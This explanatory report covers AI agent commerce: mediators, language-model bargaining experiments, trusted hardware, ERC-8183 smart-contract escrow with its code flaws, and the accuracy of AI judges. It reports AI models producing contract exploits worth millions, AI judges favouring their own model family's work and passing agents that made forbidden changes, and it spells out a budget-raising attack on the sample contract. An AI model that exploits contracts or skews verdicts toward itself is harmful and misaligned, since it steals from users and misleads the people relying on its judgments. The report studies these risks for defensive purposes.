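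*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies disputes between states, which no arbitrator can force to settle. It finds that a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator who could, by not letting a strong side discover that its opponent is weak. Suppose two agents claim the same 100, and either can insist on a costly hearing. After costs, a strong claim is worth 80 against a weak one, the weak claim is worth nothing, and two strong claims are worth 40 each.

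A strong agent that knows its opponent is weak refuses an equal split, because a hearing would give it 80. If it thinks the opponent has only a one in four chance of being weak, a hearing is worth 50 on average, so it accepts the split. The mediator can therefore propose an equal split to every pair of strong agents and to a limited number of mixed pairs, and offer the strong side 80 in the remaining mixed pairs. This also gives weak agents less reason to pose as strong ones.

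Hörner and colleagues stress that the result depends on the mediator's ability to collect information in confidence. Simple forms of direct talk can't achieve the same result because each side hears whatever the other discloses.

The power to impose is also useful in price bargaining. If the buyer's value is 100 and the seller's cost is 60, sealed offers end without a deal even though both could gain. An arbitrator could then forbid further talks, but a mediator that only proposes can't stop the two agents from trying again. An agent that expects another chance has more reason to make an extreme first offer, so the 84% figure assumes a mediator whose "no deal" is final.

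### What language models do with more information

If private information causes lost deals, one might expect agents to do better once they know each other's limits. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model dealt with copies of itself in three markets and had instructions to maximise its own gain. The researchers varied only what the agents knew about each other:

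- **Trade:** two agents swapped units of two resources. With coarse information, each knew which resource the other preferred. With full information, it knew the exact values.
- **Bargaining:** a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. With coarse information, they knew only that some price would suit both. With full information, they knew both limits.
- **Auction:** three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and so on down the list, until a bid fell short. With coarse information, agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. With full information, they knew the exact figures.

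The table gives the gains that some of the models achieved, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
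| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In the auctions, full information lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models. The ranked prices still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But more bids fell short of the asking prices, because sellers who knew how much a buyer could afford asked for more, and most models bid less as buyers once they knew the sellers' costs. The loss was largest where even the last worthwhile trade offered a wide margin, because both sides had the most to bargain over.

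In trade, full information helped the models that had struggled to find good swaps and hurt several that had already found them. With full information, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity to make such counteroffers, that agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum while the first agent's fell by 22.5. But with ten resources instead of two, and so more possibilities to search, full information raised the total for nine models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol.

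The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side gets everything or there is no deal. In the dataset job, a price of 100 would score 0.99 and a price of 149 would score 0.04. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages, full information raised their rate of agreement from 70% to 93%, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. The agent that made the first offer took most of the gain. With only two messages, the second agent could only accept or refuse, and GPT-5.1 sellers got 97% of the gain when they moved first and 0.4% when they moved second. Longer talks reduced the first mover's advantage for many models. With six messages, seven of the ten models had higher overall scores with full information than with coarse information.

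A mediator could supply the coarse information in the bargaining game by hearing both agents' limits and telling them only that a deal is possible. The agents would then negotiate the price themselves.

In an appendix, Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that proposed the deal, using four models and 30 of the trading markets. The mediator was a third copy of the model, instructed to maximise the total gain. It made one proposal, which each agent accepted or rejected in private. With full information about both sides' values, the mediator came close to the maximum. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full. They also did better than the mediator when it had only coarse information or none, because they could learn from each other's replies while the mediator had to guess.

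This fits the theoretical case for giving private information to the mediator rather than to the other side. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, so the experiment doesn't test the problem behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which is that agents may lie about their values. The mediator also had a different goal and different instructions from the negotiators, and Erdogan and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to who held the information. They also ran each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much a single market's outcome would vary by chance.

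### Models trained to bargain

A mediator is less useful if the agents can bargain well without one. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, in which each agent had a secret price limit. When a deal was possible, the agents closed it about 95% of the time on average. The most aggressive seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at three times its cost, well above the other models, and then made large concessions. As a seller, it closed 96% of possible deals and got 77% of the gain in those it closed. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the worst results on both measures, closing 86% of possible deals and getting 24% of the gain.

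These deal rates are much higher than theory suggests for a game of sealed offers, but the two are not directly comparable because the agents could make offers over ten rounds and look up past market prices. The agents also followed tendencies from their training, which may not form an equilibrium. How they split the gain varied far more than the number of deals, much as it did between the stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal.

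Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen3 models. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of another model bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the gain in most conditions, but they usually closed fewer deals. When the larger of the two sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Both models then trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. After that, the larger model closed 99% of its sales, but its share fell back to 40%, almost exactly what it had been before any training.

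The researchers attribute the reversal to the outcome reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so a model trained this way has little reason to refuse a bad deal. Before any training, the smaller model, selling to o3-mini, made deals in 4% of cases where no price could suit both sides. After the second stage, it did so in 6.5%.

Pressure from the other side can have a similar effect. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold below its cost in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price 13 times, although it recommended refusing in its explanation in 11 of those cases. The software blocked each attempt. A mediator that knows both sides' price limits could provide the same protection, because it would never propose a price outside them.

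### Confidential hardware

An agent that reveals its limit to a mediator has to trust it not to pass the number on, or to keep it for the next negotiation. One response is to run the mediator in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The negotiation then works as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the mediator's program in advance.
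2. The chip signs a statement that it is running exactly that program.
3. Each agent checks the signature and sends its limit in encrypted form.
4. The program releases a price or "no deal" and erases the rest.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this approach to inventions. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but once they have seen it, nothing forces them to pay. In the proposal, AI agents examine the invention and settle the payment inside the protected environment. If they don't agree, the details never leave that environment. The same arrangement would let a client's agent inspect a finished dataset before paying, without keeping a copy.

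The proposal assumes that the hardware is secure enough for the value at stake. If an invention is worth more than the hardware can protect, the inventor would disclose only part of it. The proposal also limits the damage from agents' mistakes with spending caps and minimum acceptable terms.

Confidential hardware replaces trust in the mediator's operator with trust in the chip's maker and design. An attacker may be able to infer secrets from a program's timing or memory use, or by tampering with a machine they possess. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys Intel's chips used to sign their statements. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary program look like a protected one, and the agents would then send their limits to it.

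Even perfect hardware would not make the agents report honestly, so the limits of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still apply. The mediator's answer can also reveal the reports held in its protected memory. If the program proposes the midpoint between the client's 150 and the provider's 60, the client can double the price of 105 and subtract 150 to find the provider's cost. An agent that may try again can also learn the other side's figure from "no deal" answers, by changing its report slightly each time until a deal appears. A posted price reveals much less. When the provider accepts 100, the client learns only that the provider's cost is at most 100.

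## Escrow in a smart contract, step by step

Once the client and the provider have agreed on a price of 100, the client can lock the money in a smart contract until somebody confirms that the dataset has arrived. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such contracts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It was submitted in February 2026 and was still a draft in late November. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The evaluator is the account that decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the client, and it can be an independent agent, another smart contract or the client itself.

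### The states of a job

The client creates the job by naming an evaluator, a deadline and the work it wants. It can choose the provider later, for instance after collecting bids, but it cannot replace the evaluator. The table shows who can act in each state and where the 100 is.

| State | Who may act | Where the 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client or the provider sets the budget. The client then funds the job or cancels it. | With the client |
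| Funded | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. | In the contract |
| Submitted | The evaluator completes or rejects the job. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. | In the contract |
| Completed | Nobody | With the provider, minus any fee |
| Rejected | Nobody | Back with the client |
| Expired | Nobody | Back with the client |

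The provider delivers the dataset outside the contract and submits only a 32-byte reference to it, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The evaluator can attach a 32-byte reason to its verdict.

### The evaluator's power

The client cannot withdraw the money after funding the job, which protects a provider that has started work. But this protection depends on the evaluator. Once the provider has submitted the dataset, only the evaluator can approve or reject it, and the standard provides no way to appeal. A rejection also closes the job. One participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum objected that a provider whose work needs only a small revision cannot submit it again. The client would have to create and fund a new job.

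If the evaluator does nothing, the client can get its money back after the deadline, however good the work was. If the provider thinks the evaluator will approve a good dataset in time with probability *q*, the provider expects to earn 100*q* − 60 from honest work, so it should take the job only if *q* is at least 0.6. When the client is its own evaluator, it can keep the dataset, wait for the deadline and take back the 100. This leaves the client with 150 and the provider with a loss of 60, as if there had been no escrow.

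An evaluator that cannot tell whether the work is good has no way to abstain. In a later forum exchange, participants discussed an evaluator that had approved a test job despite reporting insufficient confidence in its assessment.

The client can also block payment by attaching a hook, an extra contract that runs before and after most steps and can make them fail. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to use audited hooks, but the provider is at greater risk. A hook that makes every approval fail would keep the job in the Submitted state until the deadline, and no hook can block the client's refund. A careful provider therefore has to read the hook's code before starting work.

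After the deadline, the contract allows a refund but still accepts an approval, so whichever of the two transactions reaches it first decides who gets the 100.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, tested the unchanged escrow code on a local blockchain. The provider's task was to return the hash of a document, so anybody could recompute the right answer. They staged 40 cases, including some with wrong answers and some with uncooperative evaluators:

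| Evaluator | Wrong work paid | Correct work paid | Paid after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account free to decide as it likes | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| A program that checks the answer, which only its operator can run | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| The same program, which the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

These counts show what the contract permits, not how often real evaluators fail. The second row shows that an accurate check is not enough if its operator can decline to run it.

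### Paying the provider by default

BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) keeps the ERC-8183 states but reverses what happens when no one responds. A contract acts as the evaluator. In the design's main example, the client has three days after submission to dispute the work. If it doesn't, anyone can trigger the payment, and the provider receives 95 of the 100 after a 5% fee. If it does, a panel of approved voters can reject the work, and three votes to reject within the same three days are enough to refund the client.

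If too few voters respond, the provider is still entitled to payment. Otherwise, according to the design document, a client could dispute every job at no cost, wait for the deadline and get its money back. But the provider must collect in time, because after the deadline on day 30 the client can claim a refund even on undisputed work.

A participant in the Ethereum Magicians discussion also argued for paying by default, because disputes should be rare in a healthy market. But then a provider that submits an empty file gets paid if the client doesn't look at it within three days.

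### Differences between the specification and its code

The specification includes a sample contract, which departs from the rules at the step where the client pays. The rules require the client to state the budget it expects when it funds the job, and the transaction must fail if the budget has changed. The sample contract leaves out this check, and it also lets only the provider set the budget. This makes the following attack possible:

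1. The provider sets the budget at 100, and the client sends a transaction to fund the job.
2. Before the blockchain processes it, the provider raises the budget to 1,000.
3. The contract takes 1,000 from the client, provided that the client has given it permission to spend that much.

An agent that authorises exactly 100 for each job is safe, because a transfer of 1,000 fails. An agent that has given the contract open-ended permission, which saves a transaction each time, could have 1,000 locked up until the evaluator rejects the job or the deadline passes. If the evaluator checks only the quality of the work and approves it, the provider collects 1,000 for a dataset worth 150.

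The project also keeps its code in a separate repository, where the funding step does take the expected budget. The developer yongqjn (2026) called the specification's sample "drifted" and proposed replacing it with a pointer to the repository. That proposal was still open in June 2026, and the specification still contained the sample in late November, so a developer who copies the sample gets a contract without the check.

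The code also gives an administrator powers that aren't in the job rules. In the sample contract, the administrator can replace the program while it holds clients' money. The administrator can also set the platform's and the evaluator's fees as high as a combined 100%, and the contract applies the rates in force when the evaluator approves the work. An administrator could therefore wait until the provider has submitted the dataset, then raise the fees to 100% and leave the provider with nothing. The code in ERC-8183's *base-contracts* repository also lets the administrator pause jobs and withdraw funds during the pause.

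Such powers have a legitimate use, since someone may need to rescue the money if the code has a bug. But Crapis and colleagues warn against hooks that can change during a job, and that concern applies even more to the contract that holds the money. BNB Chain's design limits the platform fee to 10% and keeps refunds available even during a pause, but its owner can remove both protections by upgrading the contract.

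### Other ways to hold or release the money

The alternatives differ in who releases the money and in who can claim it if nobody approves the work or objects to it.

| Arrangement | Who releases the money | Who can claim it if nobody approves or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment (x402) | The client | The provider already has it |
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator | The client, after the deadline |
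| BNB Chain's version | Anyone, once the time for disputes is over | The provider, and after the deadline also the client |
| Authorise and capture | An operator | The client, after the hold expires |
| Deposits from both sides | The client | Nobody |
| Code-checked exchange (FairSwap) | The contract | The provider, after the time for complaints |

The x402 protocol uses direct payment, without escrow. It can charge a fixed amount, charge for actual use up to a maximum, or collect many small payments in one transaction. Sun and colleagues tested its reference code by staging failures. With the default settings, the server did the work unpaid in both cases where payment failed. Charging first solved this, but the client then paid and got nothing in both cases where the service failed, and retrying did not help. These risks are tolerable for a request that costs a cent, but much less so for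 a dataset that costs 100.

ERC-8183 grew out of the Agent Commerce Protocol, which the agent platform Virtuals built for its own market. Ethernal, a software vendor, writes that agents there at first paid each other by plain transfer. The later documentation that Sun and colleagues assessed describes escrow with an evaluator. It has the same weakness as ERC-8183, because a provider has no other way to get paid if the evaluator withholds approval.

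**Authorise and capture.** Hotels often place a hold on a guest's card and charge it later. In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify built a blockchain version of this, the Commerce Payments Protocol. The client authorises 100, which moves into escrow for a limited time. An operator then either captures the money for the provider or cancels the hold. If the operator does neither, the client can reclaim the 100 when the hold expires. Unlike ERC-8183, the protocol also has a procedure for refunds after the provider has been paid.

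*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) adds rules for coordinating this escrow with the seller's booking or ordering system. If the two have different deadlines, a seller could deliver just as the client becomes entitled to its money back. If the seller's system holds an appointment until 18:00, for example, the escrow must expire at least 30 seconds earlier to allow for differences between clocks. The seller must confirm the appointment about five minutes before the escrow expires, so that the payment has time to reach the blockchain and become final. If the operator is still too slow, the client gets its money back and the operator must pay the seller from its own funds.

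The protocol also specifies whose confirmation triggers payment for each kind of purchase. For a parcel, a signed report that the seller's system has recorded the shipment is enough, and the client might then have 24 hours to challenge it. For freelance work such as the dataset, the operator must wait until the client accepts the work or an arbitrator rules on it. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the operator is a trusted party. It cannot send the money to an address of its choice, but it can pay a seller that has not delivered. They have not yet measured the protocol in use.

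**Deposits from both sides.** Two agents can also try to do without an evaluator by putting extra money at risk. Suppose the client pays in 150, the price of 100 plus a deposit of 50, and the provider deposits 50. When the client confirms delivery, the contract returns both deposits and pays the provider 100. Until then, all 200 stays locked. A client that has received the dataset gains 50 by confirming, so it has no reason to withhold payment.

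But the client also gains 50 by confirming when it has received nothing, because the 100 is gone either way and confirming recovers its deposit. A provider that expects the client to act in its own interest can therefore deliver nothing and still collect 100. The arrangement protects the client only if the provider believes the client would give up 50 out of spite or has committed to doing so. Letting the two agree on another way to divide the 200 does not solve this, because each can then demand a concession in return for releasing the other's deposit. Agents with no spare money for a deposit can't use the scheme.

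### Exchanges in which code checks the goods

A contract can avoid these problems if it can check the goods itself. The simplest version is a hash-locked payment, in which the contract pays whoever reveals a secret that matches a published hash. The provider encrypts the dataset, sends the encrypted file to the client and publishes the hash of the key. The client locks 100 in the contract. To collect the money, the provider has to reveal the key, which the client can then read on the blockchain and use to decrypt the file. If the provider does not reveal the key by a deadline, the client gets its money back.

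This makes the payment and the release of the key a single event, but the contract checks only the key, so the file could decrypt to nonsense. To guard against this, the provider can give the client a zero-knowledge proof, before payment, that the encrypted file passes an agreed test. The proof doesn't reveal the file's contents. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have found attacks even on repaired versions of this scheme.

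FairSwap, which Stefan Dziembowski, Lisa Eckey and Sebastian Faust published in 2018, leaves the checking until after the key is public:

1. The client and the provider agree on a program that tests the file. The provider encrypts the file together with the result of every step of the test, sends all of this to the client and posts a short fingerprint of it to the contract.
2. The client locks the 100 in the contract.
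3. The provider reveals the key.
4. The client decrypts everything and repeats the test. If one of the provider's steps is wrong, or the file fails, the client sends the contract a short proof.
5. The contract checks only the disputed step and refunds the client if the complaint is correct. If it receives no valid complaint in time, it pays the provider.

A blockchain charges for computation, so checking one step instead of the whole file keeps the cost down. But the client has to be online to complain.

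Both methods work well when the client can say exactly which file it wants. If the client is buying a copy of a known film or software release, the contract only needs to compare fingerprints. If the client wants a dataset labelled, the labelled version has no fingerprint yet, so the parties need a program that can recognise good labels, and a client with a reliable one might not need the provider.

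### The oracle problem

A smart contract can read only the data on its own blockchain. If it depends on anything else, such as whether a parcel has arrived or a label is accurate, somebody has to report that information to it. Developers call the reporting service an oracle, and the difficulty of making its reports trustworthy is the oracle problem. In ERC-8183, the evaluator is the oracle. If it falsely reports that the dataset is good, the contract will work as designed and still pay the seller for a bad dataset.

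Xu is more optimistic, writing that a contract can be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court, "the judge and the executioner". This is true of his example, a computation that comes with a cryptographic proof of its result, because the contract can verify the proof itself. But for most work, the contract only carries out someone else's judgment. In the dataset example, somebody else judges the dataset before the contract moves the 100.

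Posting a hash does not change this. The hash identifies the file the provider submitted, so the provider can't later substitute another one, but it doesn't show whether the file is any good. Mohammadkhani and colleagues similarly argue that a signed record on the blockchain proves that somebody reported a shipment at a certain time, not that the carrier shipped anything.

Sun and colleagues show that an outsider also cannot work out later from the blockchain whether the evaluator was right. ERC-8183 does not require the provider's reference to depend on the file's contents, so the same reference and approval could be recorded for a good dataset or a worthless one. The two records would be identical, so no analysis of them could tell the cases apart.

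Even when a contract can check the work, it does so rigidly. Sun and colleagues had eight language models compute hashes in 64 trials. The models got the right result from their tools in every trial, but only 55 of the final answers had exactly the required format. A strict contract would not have paid for the other nine. The researchers recovered those nine with a rule that extracted the hash from the surrounding text. They then tampered with the evidence in two ways, producing 128 altered cases. An evaluator that approved whatever it received paid for all 128, while the checking program rejected them all.

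### How much agents use escrow

Most of the reported activity is direct payments. *ERC-8183 Explained*, Chatwin's article for the infrastructure vendor Dwellir, puts x402's volume at more than 600 million dollars since September 2025. Dwellir sells services to blockchain developers, so the figure deserves some caution. The 3 million dollars reported for Virtuals also changed hands without escrow. ERC-8183 escrow is available on BNB Chain's main network, but that doesn't show how much it is used.

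A related standard, ERC-8004, gives agents public identities and reviews. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain's network and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and a working service address. The part of ERC-8004 meant for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running on any of the three main networks. Sun and colleagues found no job identifier in any of the 219 detailed reviews they examined from Ethereum, so a reader cannot connect those reviews to particular paid jobs.

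### Flaws in the code

A wrong verdict costs one client or provider the value of one job. A flaw in the contract can cost much more, because the same contract holds the money for every open job. Anyone can inspect a published contract for flaws, and AI systems have become good at exploiting them to steal money.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To rule out that the models were remembering published attacks, they looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced attacks that would have stolen $4.6 million.

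OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 to test how well AI models find and fix flaws, as well as exploit them. According to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, the best model for each task found 45.6% of 120 serious flaws, fixed 41.5% of 45, and exploited 72.2% of 24. A Paradigm partner told Help Net Security that leading models could exploit fewer than 20% of the critical flaws when the project began.

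The gap between attack and defence is less certain than these percentages suggest, because the three tests used different sets of flaws. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws rated as serious could not be exploited in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) object in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that EVMBench tested only 14 combinations of models and tools, and drew on public audit contests that the models may have seen in training.

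Still, newer models are likely to do better than those in either test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a large advance over earlier models at attacking software in general. In *ExploitGym*, another general test, Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. Developers should assume that capable AI systems will examine any contract that holds a significant amount of money.

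The strongest defence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI systems that can write computer-checked proofs are now reducing that work.

The sample ERC-8183 contract has only a few hundred lines, so verifying it should be feasible. Useful properties to prove would be that the contract never pays out more for a job than the client put in, that only the evaluator can approve work, and that the client can always recover its money after the deadline if nobody has approved the work. Trying to prove that the sample follows the specification would also expose the missing budget check.

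A proof cannot correct flaws in the rules. The specification permits both a late approval and a refund after the deadline, so a verified contract would still pay whichever side's transaction arrived first. Landis and Schwartzbach's side contracts can also use a verified program's rules to harm one of the parties. If an administrator can replace the contract, the proof holds only until the next upgrade, unless the upgrade procedure requires a new proof.

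## Deciding whether the work was done

An escrow contract is only as reliable as the verdict it receives. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) argue in *RAILS*, a protocol proposed by their own company, that neither a valid payment nor a record of an agent's actions proves that the agent did the job. A signed payment shows that the client's agent had permission to spend 100, and a log shows which programs the provider's agent ran, but the labels may be wrong in either case.

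### What each kind of check can establish

The table lists the main checks, from those that leave least to opinion to those that leave most.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it depends on | Jobs it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or cryptographic proof | The result meets a condition written in code | Whether the condition captures what the client wants | Sorting a list, supplying a known file |
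| Re-execution | The same program gives the same result again | Somebody repeating the work | Calculations, data conversion |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program produced the result | The chip's maker and design | Running an agreed model on the client's data |
| AI judge | A model considers the work good enough | The model's accuracy and impartiality | Reports, designs, labels |
| Token jury | Most jurors voted for the provider | The jurors' reasons to look carefully | Disputes that people can decide from written evidence |

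Sun and colleagues use sorting as an example of a job that code can check completely. The output must be in order and contain exactly the elements of the input, and a cryptographic proof can establish both. But such proofs can take a lot of computation to produce. A proof that the provider ran some program correctly also shows that the job was done only if the proved statement is the condition the parties agreed on.

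A test that captures only part of what the client wants can pass most bad work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The obvious test, whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files, accepted 87–95% of the numbers that came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The researchers built a stricter program that also compares each number's context with its possible sources. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the numbers they checked, and most of the rest were traceable too. An escrow could use such a program to approve work, but it would refuse much good work if it rejected everything the program failed to certify.

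Re-execution takes as much computation as the job itself, so some systems use it only when somebody challenges a result before a deadline. It suits ordinary calculations better than work by language models, whose answers can vary even when the provider runs the job honestly. The parties then have to accept some differences between results, and a provider can cheat within that tolerance.

Hardware attestation, the signed statement from a protected chip, can confirm that the work was done when the client is buying the use of a particular model. For the dataset, it could show that the agreed model labelled the client's data, but not whether it labelled the data well.

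De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose that the parties agree in advance on the weakest class of evidence that can justify transferring a significant sum. A client could then require a test result rather than an AI judge's opinion. Evidence of an acceptable class can still be wrong.

### The accuracy an evaluator needs

Suppose the evaluator rejects good work with probability *a* and passes bad work with probability *b*. The provider receives the price *P* if the work passes and nothing otherwise, and good work costs it *c*.

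1. By doing the work, the provider expects to earn *P*(1 − *a*) − *c*.
2. By submitting something worthless that costs nothing to make, it expects to earn *Pb*.
3. It therefore prefers to work only if *P*(1 − *a* − *b*) is at least *c*.

With a price of 100 and a cost of 60, cheating pays more than working if the two error rates add up to more than 40%. If each is 20%, the provider expects a profit of 20 either way. If the evaluator tosses a coin, *a* + *b* = 1, and no price would make working the better choice.

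A higher price can compensate for a worse evaluator, but when both error rates are 30%, the price has to be at least 150, which is the dataset's full value to the client.

The rate *b* depends on what a cheating provider submits. Suppose the client mixes into the raw data 20 items whose correct labels it already knows, and pays only if the provider labels at least 18 of them correctly. The provider cannot tell which items they are.

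| How the provider labels | Accuracy per item | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 95% | 92% |
| With a cheap, weak model | 80% | 21% |
| By guessing between two labels | 50% | 0.02% |

A provider that guesses has almost no chance of passing, but one that uses the weak model passes about one time in five. If using the weak model costs the provider 5, careful work costs 55 more but raises the expected payment by about 72, so careful work is still the better choice. The test needs no judge, and the client has to label only 20 items itself. It works because labelling consists of many similar small tasks, so the client can hide its test items among the rest, which it can't do when it orders a single report.

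### Deposits from the provider

A provider can also put down a deposit *D*, which it gets back if the work passes and loses if the work fails. Passing is then worth *P* + *D* more than failing, so the provider prefers to work if (*P* + *D*)(1 − *a* − *b*) is at least *c*. The deposit affects this choice in the same way as raising the price by *D*, but the client doesn't pay it.

Honest providers risk losing the deposit too. A provider that does the work expects to earn *P*(1 − *a*) − *aD* − *c*, and it will refuse the job if this is negative. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of good work, the largest deposit an honest provider will accept is 100. With a deposit of 150, it would lose an average of 10 per job.

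Sometimes no deposit satisfies both conditions. With both error rates at 30%, the deposit must be at least 50 to make cheating unattractive, but honest providers refuse anything above about 33. In general, a suitable deposit exists only if the price is at least *c*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Here that minimum is 105.

Deposits therefore work better with a lenient evaluator than with a strict one. If the evaluator rejects 20% of good work and passes 40% of bad work, any deposit between 50 and 100 works. If it instead rejects 40% of good work and passes 20% of bad work, an honest provider on average only breaks even without a deposit and loses money with one.

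When the evaluator makes no mistakes but checks only some jobs, a deposit can replace most of the checking. Suppose a client re-executes a random tenth of its jobs and pays for the rest without checking them. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is 90%, and a deposit of 500 makes honest work at least as profitable as cheating. An honest provider never loses the deposit, but it needs to have 500 available to put down.

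### Measured error rates of AI judges

Where no complete test exists, developers increasingly have a language model decide whether the work was done. Sun and colleagues had 14 models score existing answers to 120 requests. Human raters had already scored the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with 24 answers at each score. With 3 as the pass mark, 48 answers were good and 72 were poor. The last column applies the accuracy condition to a price of 100, and its value must be at least 60 for the provider to prefer honest work.

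| Judge | Good answers not approved (*a*) | Poor answers approved (*b*) | 100 × (1 − *a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 8% | 79% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 35% | 39% | 26 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 40% | 26% | 34 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 52% | 22% | 26 |

None of the four judges comes close, and deposits wouldn't help. With the most lenient judge, Qwen3.5 2B, deterring cheating takes a deposit of 380, at which an honest provider's expected profit is zero. No deposit works for the other three judges.

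These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A third of the poor answers scored 2, just below the pass mark, while a cheating provider might submit something much worse. Helpfulness is also a vaguer standard than a contract would set, and three of the four models are small.

Some judges also fail to reach a verdict. GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it had used up its output allowance. Under ERC-8183, a missing verdict leads to a refund after the deadline, so for the provider it counts towards *a*.

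A language model judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which AI agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. A language model read the transcripts and decided whether each agent had succeeded. When it judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time.

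Two people also labelled 120 of the episodes. In 11 of these, the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, apparently because the conversations had gone smoothly. A stronger model passed 6. When it also had the policy document, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

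A simple rule with no AI caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the database had changed. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether each task called for a change. The parties to a contract could specify this too, by listing in the job description the changes the agent may make.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions from a benchmark of AI research agents, using a model from another company running in different software. The new judge and the official one produced the same ranking of the companies whose agents had written the papers, but the new judge passed twice as many submissions. This difference would matter little in a league table, but it matters in escrow because the pass mark decides who gets the money.

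### Preference for a judge's own model family

A judge may favour work produced by the same model as itself. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions submitted by practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so the quality of the answer could not explain the difference.

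All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming each answer's author reduced the average by only 0.09, so hiding names does not fix this. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures bias but not which judges were right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models can favour their own work even when a program can determine the right verdict. They asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and counted how often each model said that failing code would pass. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. When the models judged whether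 text followed simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12.

The cause may be familiarity. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. No judge saw its own answers, but each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the others. The estimated effect fell by 61% once the researchers allowed for how predictable the text was to each judge.

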